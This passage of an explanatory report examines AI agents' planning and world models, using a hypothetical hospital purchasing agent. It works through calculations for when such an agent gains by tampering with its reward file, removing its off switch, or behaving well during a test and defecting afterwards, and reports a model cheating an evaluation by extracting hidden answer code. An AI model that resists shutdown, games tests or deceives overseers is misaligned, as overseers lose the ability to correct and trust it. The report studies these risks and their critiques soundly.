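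However, the overseer must compare the agent's choices with the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it. The check can therefore certify the agent's knowledge only where people already have reliable knowledge. Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can mislead outside the certified transitions. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

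### Extracting the model to help overseers

Richens and colleagues see a safety benefit in recovering an agent's world model. Several proposals for safe AI depend on an accurate model that people can use to test an agent's plans before it acts, but agents may soon work in environments that people cannot model well. A model extracted from the agent would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when people would need it most. The method requires no access to the agent's internals, so an outside auditor could in principle use it on a company's private system.

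The method is far from practical. The test environment had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If a hospital stocks 30 products and records only whether each is available, there are already more than a billion possible states. Richens and colleagues leave methods that work at larger scales to future research.

The method also depends on the agent pursuing the goals that the overseer gives it, because it infers the world model from the agent's policy and a known goal. This reverses planning, which uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. If the purchasing agent secretly prefers one supplier, its choices may reflect that preference instead of its predictions. An agent that foresaw how the overseer would use its answers could also choose answers meant to mislead.

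A variation on the theorem could help an overseer learn what the agent itself expects. If the agent chooses well according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. If the purchasing agent wrongly expected B to close its depot, an overseer could discover the error before the agent acted on it. But the procedure may miss knowledge that the agent has but uses poorly when planning. Methods that examine the agent's internal states might find it.

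### When agents have a simulator and don't use it

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, studied whether agents use foresight by giving them a simulator and watching what they did. They tested nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. At each step, an agent could act in the real environment or try an action in the simulator first.

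Four of the tasks required a series of actions. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate to a target, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes onto marked squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Qian and colleagues also used four sets of questions about images, many of which involved spatial reasoning. For those questions, the simulator was a video-generation model, which sometimes produced flawed or ambiguous pictures.

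Qian and colleagues ran the experiment in three modes. In the normal mode, the agent could choose whether to use the simulator. In the invisible mode, the simulator was hidden from the agent. In the forced mode, used only for the action tasks, the agent had to simulate each action before taking it.

When the simulator was optional, models varied widely in how often they used it. On the action tasks, Llama 4 Maverick used it at least once in 99.6% of cases, while the smallest Qwen model did so in 6.6%. On the image questions, five of the nine models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Qian and colleagues also report that agents misused the simulated futures in about 15% of cases.

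Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models on the action tasks and left a seventh unchanged. Qian and colleagues' summary puts the losses at up to 5%, but their detailed results show Llama 4 Maverick falling from 35% to 27%. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, GPT-5-mini from 41% to 43% and GPT-5 from 47% to 48%. GPT-5 improved much more on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%. On the image questions, access made almost no difference to any model.

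Forcing agents to simulate lowered their average performance on all four action tasks. The simulator was exact in these tasks, so wrong predictions cannot explain the drop. The agents often repeated actions in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm one guess instead of comparing several, so a wrong guess could go uncorrected. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, though this may be because they called it more when they were already confused. The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the success rates, because Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the cases.

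These results don't show that the agents lacked foresight. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the image questions without using the simulator, and may have made whatever predictions it needed internally. The experiment also left out the Claude and Gemini models because of their cost, and OpenAI has since released more capable models than GPT-5. The small gains in the GPT-5 family might be an early sign that stronger models use simulators better, or might be noise.

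Qian and colleagues suggest training agents to decide when to simulate and what to ask the simulator. Other researchers have begun to train or design agents to look ahead. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), a world model takes the history of a household task and generates a written forecast of the next few steps. The agent uses this forecast to choose an action, and an overseer could read it too. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) moves the simulator inside the agent. The agent learns to compress possible futures into a summary that guides its next action, and it can discard bad plans in its internal representation before acting. This could leave an overseer with much less to inspect.

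A language model's own predictions can also be unreliable. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes how an agent can imagine a false fact about its environment and carry it into later decisions. For example, the purchasing agent might imagine an order has already shipped and plan the rest of the week around it. Song and Cai added a small learned model that predicts the effects of actions and keeps the agent's plans consistent with those predictions. The combination raised success rates on four planning benchmarks.

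### Why long tasks don't prove lookahead

Language-model agents can now complete tasks that take people many hours. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. Despite its name, the time horizon does not measure how far ahead a model plans, so a model that completes many-hour tasks does not necessarily plan many hours ahead.

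METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns against taking the number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test has few very long tasks and often relies on guesses about how long they would take a person.

The trend is clearer than the individual estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on its older set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times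 longer or shorter.

Equal ratios also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that tasks taking people 30 minutes were almost as easy for AI as tasks taking 2 minutes. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

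Cheating complicates the newest measurements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A model that cheats this way can pass a long task without doing most of the work that makes it long for a person.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these included longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker where success depended on judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

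Agents' success depends on the type of work as well as its length. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. Across all tasks, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

An agent can finish a long task without looking far ahead. For example, a programming agent can write a few lines, run the tests, read the error message, fix the next problem, and repeat this throughout a task that would take a person a full working day. It may consider only the next result when it chooses each step. It may also have learned from its training data which steps usually come next.

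METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours, therefore cannot be used as a measure of the depth n in Richens and colleagues' theorem. The goals in the proof require the agent to choose between options before it sees how events turn out, and every outcome counts towards success or failure. In most software tasks, an agent can try something and try again if it fails, so it can succeed with a much less accurate model of what its actions will do.

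Written reasoning can provide some evidence of planning, but models can also solve substantial problems without it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a newer OpenAI model without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimated that its 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and plausibly between 8 minutes and an hour. An overseer who reads only the written reasoning could therefore miss a fair amount of problem-solving, including any lookahead, though the test doesn't establish that the model simulated futures internally.

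Changing an agent's internal state would give more direct evidence. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, already do this to test whether a network's representation of its surroundings affects its behaviour. A similar experiment could test for planning. Suppose researchers found the purchasing agent's prediction that supplier B would close its depot, and changed it so that the depot stayed open. If the agent then switched to the cheaper supplier A, that would be good evidence that it had been buying from B because of the predicted closure.

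## The long-term planner that protects its reward

In theory, an agent that plans far enough ahead can gain by taking control of its own reward and by keeping people from switching it off. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes this argument about agents that learn what to pursue from rewards. In 2024, Cohen and four other co-authors extended it to all long-term planners. Both arguments concern an idealised agent, and critics dispute how well they apply to the agents companies train.

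### The reward and what it stands for

Suppose a program checks the hospital's shelves every evening, scores how full they are from 0 to 1, and writes the score to a file. The purchasing agent receives the number in the file as its reward. The staff intend the number to tell the agent how full the shelves are, but the agent has to work out what brings reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has observed. Reward may depend on how full the shelves are or on the number in the file. While the program works properly, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the agent can't tell which is correct.

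From there, the argument needs several premises.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person could. A person would soon suspect that only the file matters, so the agent will too.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. If it doesn't know which hypothesis is right, it runs a test whenever the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis about the shelves.
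4. The test is cheap. The agent could change the number once and see what reward arrives.
5. Some way of taking lasting control of the reward exists. An agent that can only fill in order forms may have none, but a wider range of actions makes one more likely.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents in any contest it can win. Here the opponents are the people who want to repair the file.

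The agent's horizon affects whether the test is worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.8 points a day, nobody would notice a single false entry, and the agent gives the file hypothesis a probability of only 1%. If the agent writes a 1 in the file and reward depends on the shelves, it loses 0.8 points. If reward depends on the file, it gains 0.2 points that day and can gain as much on every later day. Over N days, the expected gain is

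0.01 × 0.2N − 0.99 × 0.8

which is positive once N exceeds 396. An agent that plans a month ahead leaves the file alone, while one that plans two years ahead tries the false entry. The test then supports the file hypothesis, because the number in the file really is the agent's reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

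This kind of interference is often called wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares it to a 1954 experiment in which researchers stimulated the pleasure centres of rats' brains with electrodes. Very simple agents can do something similar without elaborate reasoning. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them.

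An agent with a long horizon would also have to keep control of its reward, because the staff would otherwise correct the file the next morning. It gains by keeping them away, and then by guarding against other threats. Some risk always remains, and more energy and equipment could always reduce it a little further. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a predicted competition for resources such as energy, which the agent wins, leaving people none for growing food. This step requires much more than the earlier ones. The agent must care so little about anything else that a tiny gain in security outweighs the harm, and it must be capable enough to win.

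Designers could also change how the agent judges its plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses designs that remove the incentive to tamper. In one, the agent evaluates predicted futures with its current reward function. If that function measures the shelves, rewriting the file would not raise a plan's score. But the designers must give the agent the function itself instead of leaving it to infer the function from rewards. The agent may also resist later corrections, because its current function gives a low score to futures in which the agent pursues something else.

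### A calculation with an off switch

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents, which prefer the plans they expect to serve a goal best over a long horizon, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control whatever the goal is. Reward-seeking agents are one example. A purchasing agent whose goal is to keep shelves full for the next ten years need not care about reward, but it still has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it could not fill shelves afterwards.

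A simple calculation shows how this incentive depends on the horizon. The purchasing agent earns 1 point per step while it runs, and at each step the staff may stop it permanently, with probability p = 0.01. It could instead spend k = 20 steps making itself unstoppable, but it would earn nothing during those steps and the staff might still stop it. Each step of delay multiplies a point's value by the discount γ.

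If the agent accepts the switch, a point t steps away is worth (γ(1 − p))ᵗ, and the sum over all future steps is

1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it removes the switch, it must first get through the k unrewarded steps, after which it earns a point at every step forever. That plan is worth

(γ(1 − p))ᵏ / (1 − γ)

| Discount γ | Accepting the switch | Removing the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.985 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
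| 0.999 | 91 | 802 |

At γ = 0.9, a point 20 steps away counts for only 12% of its full value, so the agent has little reason to give up points now for more points later. At γ = 0.999, it counts for 98%, and removing the switch is worth almost nine times as much as accepting it. The two plans are about equal at γ = 0.985. Discounts this high are used in practice. The 2023 version of Dreamer used 0.997, although its steps were moments in a video game and it had no switch to remove.

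This calculation assumes that the attempt to remove the switch always succeeds, but at γ = 0.999 the agent would still gain from trying if it had only a 12% chance of success and failure meant a permanent shutdown. Even this far-sighted agent would do better to accept the switch if removing it took more than 216 steps, or if the chance of a shutdown, p, were below about one in 50,000.

The calculation also assumes that a shutdown is worth nothing to the agent. Designers could instead credit the agent, when they stop it, with everything it would have earned by running forever. At γ = 0.999, accepting the switch would then be worth 1,000 and removing it about 980. But this works only if the agent pursues the reward that the designers wrote down. Finally, the agent in the example cares only about its points. If it also gave enough weight to obeying the staff, it would accept the switch at any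 discount.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Staying switched on, having money and having influence are useful for many goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this observation into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these make success more likely for a wide range of final goals.

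Thorstad objects that the second half of the thesis does not follow from the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that many agents would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

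In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of the thesis a mathematical form. In their model, which Thorstad sets out in detail, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy can earn from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns only the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

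For example, suppose the purchasing agent can enter an "off" state, where it stays forever, or a "running" state, from which it must choose one of two tasks and stay with it. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others, "off" has a power of 1/2. "Running" has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3. With nine tasks, "running" would have a power of 9/10.

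Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, a state has at least as much power as another if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of the other's. "Most" here means that if we start with any reward function and swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the state with more options as favour the other. A second theorem shows that when two actions lead into separate regions, and the agent can't enter either region any other way, the action leading to the region with more options is optimal at least as often as the other.

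In the example with two tasks, there are six ways to assign three different rewards to "off" and the tasks. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, and a sufficiently far-sighted agent would avoid it in the other four. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorems do not prove this.

Thorstad points out that power in this sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save whales needs it as much as one that wants to rule the world. He also shows that the result depends on how people describe the options. Suppose the designers replace "off" with a "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. With ten such states and two tasks, the best reward falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so most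 reward functions favour entering it. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like a shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour in either version.

His most important objection concerns the swapping of rewards. A person who values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her would want to rob her if those two values were swapped, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have turned out that way. Training doesn't produce values at random either, so the share of possible reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a trained agent will avoid it.

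J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a similar conclusion. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but that disempowering people could close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may predict little because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the concept is too murky to have made meaningful predictions, though he acknowledges that he is not an expert in the field.

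These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that almost any advanced agent would seek power. They weaken the off-switch calculation much less, because it concerns one particular goal and doesn't count reward functions. Companies have commercial reasons to build agents with similar goals, such as keeping a business running and growing. The risk from those agents depends on how much weight they give to other things, including obedience.

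### Whether trained agents want reward

In 2022, Turner himself raised a different objection, that a trained agent need not have reward as its goal or even represent it. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses reward to adjust the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The coin-collecting agent received reward for coins but learned to go to a particular place. An agent that received reward for full shelves might likewise come to value full shelves, or tidy invoices, and assign no value to the file.

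The objection is more convincing for some agents than others. MuZero's search relies directly on predicted reward, although its model was never trained on examples of reward tampering and may not predict the effects. Most language-model agents have no comparable component.

Foresight could also help an agent discover how to tamper with its reward. An agent that learns only by trial and error may never find out how if its first attempts lower that reward. With a sufficiently accurate world model, an agent could find the right sequence of steps in a rollout, without making the failed attempts.

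Defenders of the argument can reply that reward need not be the agent's ultimate goal. An agent that wants to win a game, and uses reward as evidence of what counts as winning, may still tamper with the reward. An agent that cares about full shelves instead of reward still has a reason to avoid being shut down if it plans far enough ahead.

Researchers disagree about what current models want. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes their behaviour as somewhat similar to reward-seeking, but aimed at apparent task success and driven largely by a jumble of motivations that did well in training. Its author doesn't think that this amounts to a coherent misaligned goal. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, present a less reassuring view. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training language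 models on human feedback, argues that current methods produce models that want high scores. He adds that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Apparent task success and a high score are both closer to the number in the hospital's file than to the state of its shelves. (A later section examines the experiments on such behaviour.)

### Shortening the horizon

If long horizons create the incentive, developers could train agents to care only about the near future. In the example, an agent that counts every point equally for the next 95 steps and ignores everything afterwards would earn more by accepting the switch. With a horizon of 96 steps, it would earn slightly more by removing the switch.

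An agent with a short horizon may be bad at long tasks. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method to address this, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, including any that set up a trick. MONA reinforces each step based only on its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later. The 20 steps spent removing the switch would bring no immediate reward, and an overseer who understood them would not approve.

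Because the overseer now supplies the foresight, the agent can use only strategies whose value a person or a trusted system can recognise in advance. An unusual order that would save the hospital money in a year might get a low rating because nobody understands it. Developers may therefore get better results by letting later rewards influence earlier steps, and competition gives them a reason to do so. The agent could also learn to choose steps that look useful to the overseer but are not.

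An agent trained with a short horizon may still acquire long-term goals. A language model has already learned from human writing how people pursue plans over years, and may continue to imitate them. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues had concerns about myopia and all the other remedies they discussed, such as training agents to imitate people. Still, MONA addresses the most important assumption in the off-switch calculation, and developers can apply it without first working out how to give an agent the right goal.

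### Good and bad reasons to seek power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions under which the risk described in this argument would become a catastrophe. He considers systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, make plans in pursuit of goals, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. The first two are that it will become possible and affordable to build these systems, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power on a large scale, for instance causing more than $1 trillion in damage. The last two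 are that this power-seeking will grow until it disempowers humanity, and that this outcome will be a catastrophe.

Being able to plan is not enough to meet these conditions. A language model may be able to write an excellent plan for taking over a company without any such plan guiding its behaviour. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith groups the requirements under the agent's ability to plan, the content of its goals and its incentives. He focuses on agents for which trying to take power would be rational, so the agent must see a realistic chance of success.

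Thorstad doubts that trained systems will be misaligned enough to meet the conditions. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He takes this as a sign that language models are much less likely than simple agents to pursue a badly worded goal to harmful extremes. The exchange is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do, because an agent with the wrong goal could give the same answer.

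*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, November 2026) drops the requirement that seeking power be rational. Taylor argues that a model could come to seek power for its own sake, either through reinforcement learning or by adopting a persona. Such a model might be excellent at tasks with clear right answers, such as hacking, but bad at judging whether an action helps a broader plan. It could then succeed at dangerous steps in a plan that has no plausible chance of working.

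In the off-switch example, an agent could cause harm by overestimating its chance of removing the switch. If the true chance is 1%, the attempt is worth about 8 points at γ = 0.999, far less than the 91 points for accepting the switch. An agent that wrongly puts the chance at 20% values the attempt at about 160 points and goes ahead. It will almost certainly fail, but it could harm patients during the attempt, for example by cutting off orders.

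Taylor concludes that this danger will arrive before the danger from competent power-seekers. He recommends more emphasis on option control, or limiting what an agent can do instead of relying on its goals. He supports his argument with three scenarios, so his timing is speculative. But his central point is hard to dismiss, because skill at individual steps and judgment about whole plans can develop at different speeds.

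### Why testing may fail

Cohen and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of a sufficiently capable long-term planner. An agent's good behaviour in a test where it cannot escape control shows little about what it would do if it could, and a test that gives it a real chance to escape is itself dangerous. Testers can offer a fake chance instead, but an agent that can predict its overseers may realise that they are watching.

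In the off-switch example, suppose the hospital tests the agent for 50 steps and will permanently stop it if it touches the switch. At γ = 0.999, the agent can accept the switch during the test and remove it afterwards. This plan is worth about 500 points, compared with 91 for accepting the switch forever and nothing for getting caught. Its test record would look the same as that of an agent with γ = 0.9, which does not plan to remove the switch.

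The agent doesn't have to be certain that it is in a test. Removing the switch immediately is worth 802 points, but only if no test is under way. Waiting 50 steps is worth about 500 in either case. The agent therefore does better to wait if it thinks the probability of a test is above about 38%.

This reasoning implies that good behaviour in a test is only weak evidence that an agent is safe, so anyone who already believes the agent is dangerous can explain away every test it passes. But the problem applies only to agents that recognise tests, plan beyond them and behave well until they end. Tests could still catch less capable agents, including the bad planners that Taylor describes, and those failures would warn developers about training methods that they also use for more capable agents. Researchers could also look for evidence other than behaviour, in an agent's internal states or in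 how developers trained it.

### The proposal to forbid such agents

Because tests may not be able to show that these agents are safe, Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planners. They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build them. Their proposed system of mandatory reporting and production controls would let regulators act before a dangerous agent exists. The proposal would exempt many AI systems, including chess programs and agents whose abilities fall below the limit.

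Others want broader restrictions. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, and call for an aggressive policy response. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if they must. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has also proposed Scientist AI, a design meant to predict without pursuing goals.

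A ban would do unnecessary harm if the argument for it turned out to be wrong. Thorstad thinks that the level of government interest in existential risk from AI requires a correspondingly strong argument, and that claims about power-seeking do not yet provide one. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. He blames recent security breaches on training that optimises narrow measures of success, and recommends focusing models on specific fields with carefully calibrated measures. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* likewise argues that the useful interventions are usually less sweeping than predictions of catastrophe suggest.

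A ban would also be hard to define. Regulators would need to know how far ahead an agent plans, but developers cannot tell that from the length of the tasks the agent completes, and an agent may learn to plan without being designed to. Limits on computing power or other resources are easier to check, but they would also restrict large systems that do no long-term planning. Long horizons also often make an agent useful. The hospital's agent, for example, saved money by looking twelve months ahead instead of three.

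*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Under such a rule, the hospital might let its agent plan a year of orders but require a signature after every ten. Regulators could check compliance without knowing the agent's goals or planning horizon. The rule would stop the agent from carrying out a 20-step plan to remove the switch if the person who signs can recognise what the first ten steps are for.

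## Agents that set their own goals

A long-term planner can be dangerous even if people chose its goal, and some agents pursue goals that nobody chose. Researchers build some of these agents on purpose, hoping that an agent that invents its own tasks will keep learning without people writing each one. Other agents acquire unintended goals in training, or drift away from the goals in their instructions. Designers can make an agent record the goals it is built to generate, but overseers have to infer accidental goals from other evidence.

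### How an autotelic agent works

An autotelic agent generates its own goals and learns to reach them. The term comes from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", and the idea comes from research on robots that learn the way children do. A child stacking blocks chooses the task, judges whether the attempt worked and moves on to another task, often without a reward from an adult.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define a goal as a pair

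g = (z, R)

where z is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates a block should end up at, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. R serves as the success test and lets the agent reward itself.

The agent repeatedly observes its situation, draws a goal from its goal generator and tries to reach it. After each attempt, it scores the result with the success test and updates its policy. It can also learn from failures. If it tried to push a block to the edge of a table and the block stopped in the middle, it can treat the attempt as a successful example of pushing the block to the middle.

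Colas and colleagues count any agent that selects its own goals as autotelic, even if engineers wrote the goal descriptions and the tests for success, as they did in most of the work surveyed. More advanced agents learn the descriptions and tests too. Some methods train a second network to predict which goal the agent was pursuing from the states it visited, and reward the agent when its goal is easy to predict. This pushes the agent towards goals with clearly different results.

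Most of these agents can only generate goals that resemble situations they have already encountered. IMAGINE, an agent from 2020, got around this limit by recombining the words of familiar goals. An agent that has learned "grasp the red cup" and "push the blue box" could attempt "push the red cup" without having seen it happen.

### Choosing what to practise

An agent that chooses goals at random wastes time on those it has mastered and those it can never reach. The learning-progress rule favours goals on which the agent's competence is changing fastest. Unlike a rule that favours goals of medium difficulty, it avoids goals that the agent reaches half the time by luck, since practice won't improve its success rate on them.

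Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, applied the rule to a simulated robot arm. The arm spent about 10% of its episodes testing itself. Its competence at a kind of goal was its success rate over the last 300 tests, and its learning progress, LP, was the change from the 300 tests before those. The probability of practising goals of kind i was

pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LPᵢ| / Σ|LPⱼ|

where N is the number of kinds and ε is the share of choices made at random.

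Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent uses this rule to practise in a simulated hospital.

| Goal | Competence before | Competence now | Practice with ε = 0 | Practice with ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast next week's glove use | 0.10 | 0.50 | 98% | 72% |
| Fill in an order form | 0.95 | 0.96 | 2% | 15% |
| Get a discount from a firm that never gives one | 0 | 0 | 0% | 13% |

With no random choices, forecasting gets 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01 + 0), or about 98% of the practice. The robot arm used ε = 0.4, so it kept trying goals that showed no progress and could detect if one became learnable. The formula uses the absolute value of LP so that the agent also practices skills it is losing. If its competence at order forms fell from 0.95 to 0.55, they would get as much practice as forecasting.

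The arm first learned to reach a point, then to push a cube. Later it learned to lift a cube into place and to stack cubes. The order of these two varied between runs and depended partly on lucky early successes. When the researchers distorted its perception of one cube, the arm recovered 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for a version that chose what to practise at random.

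### From Voyager to SIMA 2

Language models let agents state their goals in ordinary sentences. An early example was Voyager, a 2023 agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play Minecraft. Voyager's designers told GPT-4 to aim for as many different discoveries as possible. GPT-4 then proposed each task based on what the agent was carrying, what was nearby and which earlier tasks had succeeded. It wrote a program for the task and checked the result. Voyager saved the programs that worked and reused them, so it gained skills without any change to GPT-4.

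In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) went further by training the agent on its own attempts. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. It first learned mostly from recordings of people playing. Two other Gemini models were then used to improve it in unfamiliar games. A "task setter" proposed tasks that seemed achievable from the current situation, and a reward model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success.

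The team tried this in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village that SIMA 2 had never trained on. On a fixed set of tasks, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire, SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. But the reward model that produced these scores had also guided the training, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model scored highly.

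In a second, more convincing test, the team let the task setter choose the tasks but told it to focus on skills that help a player advance. People then told the trained agent what to do and watched how far it got. Within an hour it built a shelter, getting much further through the game than the original SIMA 2.

SIMA 2 also practised in worlds generated by Genie 3, a world model that produces a realistic scene and updates it as the agent moves. After practice in city scenes, its scores on the training tasks often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Like Dreamer's world model, Genie 3 supplies experience for training, but SIMA 2 doesn't use it to compare possible actions before choosing one. The SIMA Team reports that the agent still struggles with very long tasks and has a short memory.

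### Whose goals they are

Whether an agent is autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals, depends partly on where people draw its boundary. In SIMA 2's training, one model picks the tasks and another attempts them, so the agent sets its own goals only if the model that picks the tasks counts as part of it. Otherwise, it follows another model's instructions. A similar case is Agent57, a game-playing agent that automatically adjusts how much weight it gives to exploring. Its designers never described this as setting goals, but Colas and colleagues point out in their survey that Agent57 is autotelic if the adjusting mechanism counts as part of the agent.

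There is a good case that the goals still belong to the designers, since the SIMA Team could redirect the practice by rewording the task setter's prompt, and the robot arm chose among kinds of goals that people had written. Designers are responsible for the rule they choose, but they don't choose each goal it produces and may not know what those goals will be. Similarly, a manager who tells a new buyer to work on whatever she is improving at fastest has not asked her to become an expert on gloves, even if that is the result.

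Agents that set their own goals, called autotelic agents, are harder to test. A hospital with a complete list of its agent's goals can test the agent on each one and remove any it dislikes. Colas and colleagues warn that an autotelic agent's possible behaviours may soon become too numerous for an experimenter to handle, though they consider this perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents. They suggest measuring how widely the agent explores, how well it does on goals it has not practised, and how quickly it learns tasks that people set later. These tests measure the agent's abilities but don't establish whether its goals are acceptable.

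For example, the purchasing agent might generate the goal "get an order approved at the first attempt" and improve at it quickly. The learning-progress rule would then make the agent practice that goal more, and it might learn which details managers overlook, a skill nobody at the hospital would have asked it to learn.

An overseer could require approval for each new goal before the agent practises it. This is feasible for agents like Voyager and SIMA 2, whose tasks are written as sentences, but much harder if a goal is a list of numbers. Even then, a reviewer who can read the goal about orders could easily approve it because it sounds useful. The overseer also has to check the success test, since an agent learns to do whatever the test rewards, even if the sentence describes something else.

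### Goals acquired by accident

The coin-collecting agent described earlier, which kept going to the coin's old location, had no goal generator. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used it to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can be more dangerous than losing the skills, because a competent agent can do more harm than one that gets stuck.

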